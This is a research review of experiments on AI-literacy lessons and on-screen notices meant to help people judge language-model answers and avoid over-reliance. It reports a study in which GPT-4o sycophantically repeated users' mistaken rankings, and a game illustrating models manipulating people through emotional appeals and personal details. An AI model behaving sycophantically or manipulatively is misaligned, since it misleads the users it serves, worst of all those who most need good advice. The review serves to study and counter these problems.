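Trust in AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among people who watched the video. The two falls differ by only 0.06 points, which is not statistically significant. The video group lost nearly as much trust as the players but was still easier to persuade, so lower trust alone does not explain the players' resistance. Fan and colleagues could not have seen this if they had surveyed only the players.

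A mediation analysis led to the same conclusion. Trust did not explain the game's effect, because the game did not lower trust more than the video did, and people with less trust were no harder to persuade. Self-rated literacy did not explain the effect either, because although the game raised it, people who rated their literacy higher were no harder to persuade.

This is evidence against trust as the main route, although it can't exclude a small contribution. The question was about AI in general, and participants answered it before they met the agent, so trust in a particular agent could still matter. In the hotel scenario, however, players rated the agent as more truthful than the video group did (6.17 versus 5.31 on a 7-point scale) and more persuasive, yet a smaller share of them chose a hotel it promoted.

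The reason trust fell in both groups is also unclear. Fan and colleagues suggest it fell because the game and the video both discussed AI's limitations. People may also give lower ratings simply because they are answering the same question again, and there was no group without a lesson to test this against.

The game may have worked partly because it taught people about persuasion. Besides covering token prediction, it gave examples of manipulation, had players choose persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. Earlier experiments found that telling people about a chatbot's motive made the chatbot less influential, so a similar lesson that didn't explain training might have worked as well. Fan and colleagues recommend a more closely matched control group.

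### Resisting a request and judging an answer

Fan and colleagues counted only how often people gave in and did not measure appropriate reliance, so someone who refused every request would have got the best possible result. Refusing makes sense when an agent asks for money for no reason, but it makes less sense when a genuine charity asks for a donation or when the featured hotel is the best of the five on offer.

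Players gave in less often in all three scenarios, including the charity donation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. They also see signs of discernment, because among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 versus $62.54) and less to the manipulative agent ($43.18 versus $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, so if the game changed who refused, the remaining players and video watchers are no longer comparable.

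The hotel scenario would test judgement more directly if the agent promoted the best hotel to half of the participants and a poor one to the other half. A lesson that improved judgement would make people less likely to choose the poor hotel but no less likely to choose the best one.

### A video about the mechanism

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Allison Chen at Princeton University asked people to judge answers. The team made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. All three included the same short account of how models learn from data. The machine video then explained how a model generates text, the tool video covered what models are useful for, and the companion video described them as potential social partners.

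In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing watched one of the videos or none. The machine video did not reliably lower trust. People who saw it felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video (4.98 versus 4.48 out of 7) and more confident about getting models to do what they wanted. They were no less likely to think that models have mental abilities such as intentions. Only the companion video changed those beliefs, and it strengthened them. Explaining how models work therefore doesn't necessarily make people wary of them or less likely to believe they have minds.

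In August 2025, the researchers recruited 611 more people and kept 604 in the analysis. They gave participants eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and explained its answer in about 100 words. Half of its answers were right. Half contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that divers can visit the city and later that diving there is banned, and right and wrong answers were equally likely to do so.

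Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, whichever video they had seen. But people who had watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. They agreed with 87 percent of Theta's consistent answers and 57 percent of its contradictory ones, compared with 85 and 62 percent across all participants.

This is a useful skill, but it couldn't help people identify which of Theta's answers were right. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a sign of error. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and contradicts itself in 4 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Someone who rejects only the contradictory answers will accept 95 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. In the experiment, people following the same rule would have accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

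Chen and colleagues did not test whether the videos changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Across all groups, participants agreed with 80 percent of the wrong answers and 71 percent of the right ones. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that people could spot the errors. The researchers had chosen questions most people would not know the answers to.

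### A short text about mechanism and limits

Researchers were testing lessons of this sort before ChatGPT appeared. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin published a paper in 2022 on how lessons in machine learning affect lay people's reliance on machine-learning models. According to *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), an experiment Chiang and Yin published in 2021 found that a short text warning that a model does worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, which the paper also cites, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru wanted to know whether such results, which came from simulated AI systems, would hold for a language model.

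They recruited Estonian pupils in their final year of school and analysed the answers of 36. All read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Nineteen also read an explanation of next-token prediction, a section on limitations and risks with screenshots of real mistakes, and advice on using ChatGPT wisely. These pupils spent 4.3 minutes reading on average, and the other 17 spent 0.9 minutes.

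The pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles designed for younger children, each with an answer from GPT-4o. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Pupils could accept each answer, or reject it and choose from four alternatives.

| | Full lesson (19 pupils) | Introduction only (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Gap between the two shares | 14 points | 25 points |

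The lesson significantly increased the share of right answers that pupils rejected, from 19 to 37 percent. It also reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted, but not significantly. If anything, pupils who had the lesson were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although Puppart and Aru did not test this difference.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made pupils distrust ChatGPT in general, because distrust should also have made them accept fewer wrong answers. Pupils did accept fewer wrong answers, by 7 points, and the published statistics are compatible with a change between a fall of about 27 points and a rise of about 13. With so few pupils, these results could easily come from a lesson that lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount, as the distrust lesson did in the earlier invented example.

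The time pupils took supports the same conclusion. Pupils who spent longer on the answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were right or wrong, so taking longer wasn't linked to greater accuracy. The lesson didn't make pupils take longer to decide.

Rejecting a wrong answer also did little to help pupils who couldn't solve the puzzle. The 36 pupils rejected wrong answers 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times, or 32 percent of the time. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25 percent of the time.

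This experiment is too small to settle much. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had read the full lesson in under 30 seconds, so those left in that group may have been more diligent than the pupils they were compared with. Still, research on a different task supports the concern about general suspicion. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI system that became less accurate over time. According to their research centre, TRR 318, urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

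### Learning which questions to ask

A lesson can also teach people to use a model for some questions and not others. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Julie Ayre and colleagues at the University of Sydney worked with members of the public to write short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 619 Australian adults to an animation of 3 minutes 40 seconds, seven images with the same messages, or an unrelated infographic on healthy eating. All the participants had used ChatGPT recently and none had a university degree. The researchers excluded 27 people who failed checks for fraudulent responses and analysed the answers of the other 592.

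Participants then rated whether they would ask ChatGPT a series of questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Lower-risk questions were about general knowledge, such as "What is gout?" Higher-risk questions were requests for advice that would usually need a clinician, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids.

| | Animation | Images | Healthy-eating infographic |
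|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (correct answers out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |

Both lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT the higher-risk questions but did not change their willingness to ask the others. People's overall trust in ChatGPT also fell, so someone who looked only at the trust ratings would wrongly expect them to be less willing to use it for everything.

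The selective change is encouraging, but participants were partly repeating what they had just learned. The images included examples of questions to try and to avoid. Nobody saw an answer from ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether people became better at recognising a bad one. It also measured intentions, and the researchers point out that people often don't do what they intend.

A rule about which questions are safe can become outdated too. Ayre and colleagues wrote their rule between November 2023 and May 2024 and mention that ChatGPT has since gained the ability to search for sources. If newer models answer some of the higher-risk questions well, people who still follow the rule will miss those answers, but if the models answer them badly with more convincing references, the rule will still be useful.

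### Practice at checking

The lesson with the most practice produced some of the most promising results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. Pupils then discussed common faults in models' answers. In small groups, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the answer would be satisfactory, tried the prompt, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

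Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to help with six science problems different from the workshop exercises. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained the necessary details, and half left some out, so they tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. The pupils did not know that the prompts differed in this way.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
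|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Difference | 22.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Asked a further question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer incomplete prompts and asked more follow-up questions when they did accept one. It is less certain that they were better at telling the two types of prompt apart. Clerc and colleagues calculated an index called *d*′, which separates the ability to discriminate from a general tendency to accept or reject:

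*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of complete prompts accepted, and *F* is the share of incomplete prompts accepted. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who accepts both types equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but the difference was not significant (p = .15).

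The same formula can measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It gives about 0.4 for the Estonian pupils who had the full lesson and 0.7 for those who did not, based on their average acceptance rates. The Estonian lesson therefore seems to have made pupils worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the French workshop seems to have made participants better at it, though neither change is statistically reliable.

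Clerc and colleagues found a clearer difference between the groups in how pupils judged the chatbot's answers. Pupils in both groups were more likely to judge an answer correct after a complete prompt than after an incomplete one, as they should have been, and the workshop made this difference larger. The researchers describe the workshop group's judgements as more accurate, but they didn't collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they couldn't check each judgement against the answer the pupil had seen. They relied instead on tests showing that complete prompts usually produced good answers and incomplete prompts poor ones. The analysis also covered only cases where pupils accepted the suggested prompt, and the workshop had changed which prompts they accepted.

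The workshop may also have changed how well pupils did after rejecting a prompt. When pupils without the workshop replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored 4.3 points lower than when they accepted it. Pupils who had attended the workshop showed no such drop. In the earlier formula for the final score, the loss from rejecting an answer likewise depends on how well a person does without help. Teaching people to write a good replacement reduces the harm from unnecessary suspicion, even if they are no better at knowing when to be suspicious.

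Trust seems to have mattered little here. The pupils filled in a questionnaire about AI that included questions on trust, and their answers didn't change reliably in any of its six sections after the workshop. Their answers also didn't predict their scores on the science problems (a correlation of 0.01). Clerc and colleagues suggest that such questionnaires measure how competent people feel rather than what they do.

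The study's main weakness is that the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly assigning pupils, so one group may have been better at science from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and those pupils may have differed from the ones who came to both. The groups' final scores differed by about one point out of 20, and pupils could use the chatbot throughout, so the result is weak evidence of how much science they learned.

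### Teaching people to avoid an echo

People can also get better help from a model by changing how they ask. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson about sycophancy on 60 people with little chatbot experience. Participants ranked items in imagined survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and gave a final ranking. They did this for two situations before the lesson and two after it.

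The model often repeated its users' mistakes. People's first rankings included an average of 2.2 items that did not belong in the experts' top six, and each additional wrong item was associated with 0.26 more wrong items in the model's recommendations. People who started with worse rankings therefore received worse advice, although they needed good advice most. Final rankings were less accurate when the model repeated more of a person's errors.

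All 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and how to avoid it by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking the model to criticise their ideas, and requesting evidence.

After the lesson on sycophancy, the model was less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26, plausible range 0.09 to 0.73). But it carried over wrong items as often as before, only in different positions, and people's final rankings were no more accurate than those of the group that received general advice.

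Some of the improvement may not come from the lesson. The group that learned about sycophancy started well above the other group on a related measure, which was how closely the order of the model's wrong items matched the order of the user's. An unusually high starting figure often falls when researchers measure again, even without a lesson in between. The experiment also can't show whether the introductory video helped, because both groups had watched it.

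Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the model may repeat a user's items simply because having them in the conversation makes them more likely to appear in what comes next. If so, asking for criticism won't remove the problem while the mistaken ranking is still in the conversation. A user could ask for the model's ranking without first sharing their own, which would at least give them an independent ranking to compare with theirs.

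### A workshop with young adults of colour

Few lessons cover how models treat people of different backgrounds. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop held on the American West Coast in summer 2026 with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic adults aged 18 to 24. The workshop's main purpose was to design better chatbots for mental health support, but it also had participants practise criticising ChatGPT's replies and taught them about problems such as stereotypes, excessive agreement and made-up facts.

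Several participants found that ChatGPT gave generic advice or made wrong assumptions about them. One told it that she was an Asian international student who felt burnt out and worried about disappointing her parents. It replied as though she were an immigrant building a new life, and recommended self-care. She thought the reply treated a problem rooted in family and culture as purely personal. Participants wanted chatbots to ask about a person's background instead of guessing.

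Twelve people attended both days and completed a survey before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated ChatGPT literacy (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| Trust in information or advice from chatbots (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 2.92 |
| General attitude to AI (1 to 5) | 3.23 | 3.59 |
| Willingness to tell a chatbot about themselves (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.06 |

Literacy scores rose and trust fell, but the changes were small and the workshop had no control group. Trust fell by five points in total across twelve people, equivalent to five of them each dropping one point. Jeon and colleagues present the figures only as descriptive. After two days of discussing a chatbot's faults, participants may also have thought that the organisers expected them to trust it less.

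The participants' attitude to AI became more positive, and they said they would tell chatbots slightly more about themselves, so the changes, if real, don't amount to a general turn against AI. The participants may have hoped that sharing more would stop a chatbot from making wrong assumptions. The researchers regard this as a gap in understanding, because the participants seldom discussed what sharing so much would mean for their privacy.

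### Which lessons improve judgement

The lessons differ in so many ways that any result is hard to attribute to their content. In the table, "mechanism" means how a model produces text, and "limits" means the mistakes it makes.

| Lesson | Content | Length | Test | Evidence on telling good from bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Mechanism and persuasion | About 15 minutes | Straight afterwards | Not measured, but more resistance to requests |
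| Chen and colleagues | Mechanism | Under 5 minutes | Straight afterwards | Stronger reaction to contradictions |
| Puppart and Aru | Mechanism, limits and tips | About 4 minutes | Straight afterwards | More right answers rejected |
| Ayre and colleagues | Limits and which questions to ask | Under 4 minutes for the animation | Straight afterwards | Less intention to ask higher-risk questions only |
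| Clerc and colleagues | Mechanism, limits and practice | 2 hours | Two days later | Better judgement of answers, but no reliable gain with prompts |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Sycophancy and prompting | Two videos | After the videos | No gain in final accuracy |
| Jeon and colleagues | Limits, criticism and design | 2 days | End of the workshop | Not measured |

The best evidence of improved judgement comes from the French workshop, which gave pupils practice at checking, but the study covered only one school and had no random assignment. The workshop also lasted about thirty times as long as the Estonian text, so the extra time may explain its results as much as the practice does. The French pupils judged prompts and science answers, while the Estonian pupils judged solutions to puzzles, which may be harder to check.

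Practice probably still helps more than an explanation of the mechanism alone, because a model produces both right and wrong answers by predicting the next token. Knowing this may change how much people trust answers in general, but it doesn't show them which answers are wrong. For that, they need to look for signs that are more common in wrong answers than in right ones, such as a contradiction, a missing detail or a source that doesn't support the claim. An explanation of the mechanism can help if people learn from it where to look, for instance that they should check references because a program that predicts text can produce ones that look right but don't exist.

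Information about a model's strengths might also help. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons describe the tasks on which a model is reliable, so that learners don't hear only about its failures. Ibrahim and colleagues propose simple reports on how a model is likely to perform, because few users know what a score of 85 percent on a technical benchmark means for their own questions. These reports would have to be updated as models change, because a pupil who learned in 2024 which puzzles GPT-4o got wrong would now doubt many answers that current models get right.

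A fairer comparison would give every group the same amount of teaching. One group would learn how language models work, another would learn about their limits, a third would practise checking answers, and a fourth would study something unrelated. All four would then judge the same mixture of right and wrong answers, and repeat the task a month later with a newer model. None of the seven studies tested people more than two days after a lesson, so nobody knows whether the effects last. Brief on-screen notices, like those in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), don't need a lasting effect because people see them while they are deciding.

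None of these experiments tested whether a lesson helps people recognise biased answers, although several lessons mentioned bias. LLMimic used the association between nurses and women as an example in its pretraining stage. A player could learn from this why a model calls a nurse "she" and still not notice when it happens. To check for bias, a user would have to ask the same question again with the name or sex changed and compare the two answers. This check is easy to teach and practise in a classroom.

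## Experiments with notices, confidence wording and sources shown during use

Notices shown next to a language model's answer can reduce over-reliance, but some also seem to make people ignore good advice. In one large experiment, links to accurate sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although most participants never opened a link. None of the notices in these experiments were about bias.

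### A disclaimer, highlighting and a missing answer

For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson recruited 400 American adults online and offered a small bonus for correct answers. Each person attempted two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. Some people started with the logic questions and others with the jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

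One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second saw the same advice and a disclaimer with a reminder to verify the information because "I may not have complete information about your context". A third saw uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37 percent and in pink if it was between 37 and 61 percent. The fourth saw an argument for an answer but had to work out the answer themselves.

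The table covers only the cases in the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The shares of wrong advice that people followed, and the gaps, were calculated from the published ratios by subtraction.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
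| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced over-reliance. People in these groups also followed less of the correct advice, though those decreases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer seemed to reduce over-reliance while increasing how much of the correct advice people followed.

Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04), and neither of the other changes raised it significantly. However, the ratio can also rise when people become more suspicious of all advice. If people given ordinary advice had followed 20 percentage points less of both kinds, the ratio would have risen to about 1.28, with no change in the difference between the two shares. The disclaimer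 also increased that difference, so general suspicion doesn't explain its result. Chance might, because this was the only significant result among the twelve comparisons of the ratio that the researchers made across the two tasks.

The disclaimer did not reliably help with the jars. The version without a stated answer required people to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves, and many did not. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91 to 67 percent when it was good and from 85 to 57 percent when it was bad.

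Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall, people were right 36 percent of the time before seeing the model's advice and 46 percent after. They would have reached 62 percent if they had chosen the right answer whenever they or the model had it. Their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

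### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers and often include links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of both on 308 American adults. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant that Allison Chen's team also used a year later. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

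| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first two gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

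Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When participants opened one before judging a wrong answer, they answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent when they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways. Even after opening a source, they were wrong in most cases, although the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate.

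The links also made people more confident in Theta's answers, even when the answers were wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised confidence on a 7-point scale from 4.55 to 5.50 for right answers and from 4.92 to 5.43 for wrong ones. Some participants wrote that an answer was more credible simply because it had sources. Kim and colleagues warn that invented or irrelevant links might therefore increase over-reliance, but they did not test this.

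Contradictions were another useful sign of a wrong answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the right answers contained a contradiction, so contradictions were a more reliable sign here than in Chen's later experiment. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the contradictory wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3 percent of the time. The researchers did not add the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

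People may not look for such signs without help. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. When the researchers later suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, people gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

### When most answers are right

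In both experiments, the model was deliberately made wrong half the time so that researchers could observe enough errors. Current models are right much more often on many ordinary questions, and this changes which aids are worth having. The next table estimates final accuracy if the model were right 90 percent of the time and people followed right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiments. For the logic questions, it uses the earlier formula for the final score, with people right 36 percent of the time on their own. For the factual questions, it reweights the published accuracy figures.

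| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions** | | |
| Ordinary advice | 47% | 72% |
| Disclaimer | 51% | 75% |
| Highlighting | 46% | 65% |
| Answer left out | 48% | 68% |
| **Factual questions** | | |
| Answer alone | 44% | 63% |
| With explanation | 48% | 72% |
| With sources | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 51% | 74% |

Highlighting lowers accuracy by about one point when the model is right half the time and by seven points when it is right nine times in ten, because users then have few wrong answers to catch and many right ones they could mistakenly reject. On the factual questions, sources alone work best when the model is right half the time. Once it is right more than about 57 percent of the time, sources with an explanation work better, even though explanations encourage over-reliance. These estimates are subject to all the uncertainty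 in the original results, including doubt about whether the disclaimer helps.

People would probably follow more of an AI's advice, including the occasional wrong answer, if it were more accurate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that was wrong 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less.

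A general warning also becomes less informative as a model improves. If nine answers in ten are right, a notice under every answer is a false alarm nine times in ten. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it, as they do with other frequent false alarms. Participants in their experiment saw only four pieces of advice, too few to show whether this happens. The researchers suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are particularly likely, which would require a way to predict them.

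Most people already know that generative AI can make mistakes, which is the point of the standard notice. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), 70 percent said that it makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents marked the words they liked and disliked in sample notices, they disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred advice to check the results. The researchers, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, measured these preferences but did not test which wording makes people check more. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers were ineffective, but its evidence is weak because it relied on ratings from 52 mostly young, well-educated people and did not measure whether they had read the notices.

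### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A notice could be more useful if it changed with the answer. A language model's own probabilities contain some information about which answers are likely to be right, but its usual explanations leave out much of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information people miss. In the first of two main experiments, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities.

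The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

Participants were also too confident in the models' answers to the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and someone used to better answers from a chatbot could reasonably have expected more. Overconfidence is a separate problem from a low AUC, because a warning could lower every estimate without helping people tell which answers were wrong.

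In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", or close variants. People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. Long explanations also made them more confident than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and how sure the model was.

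At this stage the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, for example where a low-probability answer had come with "I am not sure". In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and nobody used an assistant whose wording consistently reflected its confidence. Users of such an assistant might learn to pay more attention to the wording, or might stop noticing it.

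Matched wording improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to improve on it. Outside an experiment they could look the answer up, so a well-placed "I am not sure" would be most useful there.

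Hedging on its own may only make people more cautious. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but no more accurate.

### Newer tests of confidence labels

The 2026 experiments address related questions, but none repeats the work of Bo and colleagues or Kim and colleagues with a current model. In the largest, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a team from the University of Copenhagen and Meta showed 5,151 people a chatbot's reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The reply came with a confidence label, a percentage, information about sources, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but these disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. People were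 sceptical of medical replies whichever indicator they saw.

These were ratings, so they don't show whether anyone would have accepted more right answers or fewer wrong ones. Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason the effects were small. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was how much of the answer was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. The indicator was meant to guide users' checking, but one user took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

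Explaining an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 both for those who got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and for those who got none. The two groups' self-reported reliance didn't differ significantly either. People were, however, more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

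### An assistant that shows what it can do

Companies also show signs of an AI's ability on the screen, which could raise trust even if the quality of the answers stays the same. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested this in July 2026 with 270 American Reddit users. Participants saw a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, and also added topic tags and a fact-check for others. Half of the versions included a short panel headed "Why this analysis".

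People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably trust it more. The panel did not reliably change trust or make the assistant seem more intelligent either. The researchers measured trust in three parts: ability, benevolence (whether the assistant seems to have the user's interests in mind) and integrity. One integrity statement was "This AI assistant provides unbiased information", and few other experiments on screen design include a statement about bias. Integrity averaged 4.81 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.40 for ability. The analysis combined the statement about bias with two others about honesty and integrity, so we can't tell what people thought about bias in particular.

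Participants also took the 17-question AI literacy test that Tully and colleagues had used. People with higher scores were more likely to notice the difference between one function and three. Literacy did not reliably change any of the other relationships the researchers examined, including the link between how intelligent the assistant seemed and how much people trusted it. The average score was 13.5, so the sample included few people who knew little about AI.

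The test is also a poor measure of what people know about bias, because someone could get full marks without knowing that a language model's answers can favour one group over another. The correct answer to the question about why data should not be taken at face value is that data require interpretation, and "always biased" is one of the wrong options. The correct answer to the question about a key ethical issue is "privacy".

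### Why these notices would miss bias

The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment was about missing context, and the other aids were about whether an answer was correct. Some of these aids could mislead a user who was looking for bias. The highlighting rule colours words red when they are improbable given what the model learned, so in the earlier example about the nurse it would mark "he" and leave "she" unmarked. A stereotype is often the most probable continuation, so the model's confidence would make it look safe.

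Sources can show that each statement in an answer is true, but not that the answer left out half of the argument. Looking for contradictions wouldn't help much either, because a biased answer can be consistent.

A general notice about bias is unlikely to fill this gap, since the one DiGiuseppe and Robison showed people before a conversation had almost no effect. A more specific notice might do better, such as one that appears when a recruiter asks a model to screen applicants and identifies the group that the model favoured in past tests. Researchers could not measure its effect with an answer key, as they did for logic questions and trivia. They would have to give recruiters biased recommendations for matched candidates, show the notice to half of the recruiters, and compare how much each half's final choices depended on the candidates' names.
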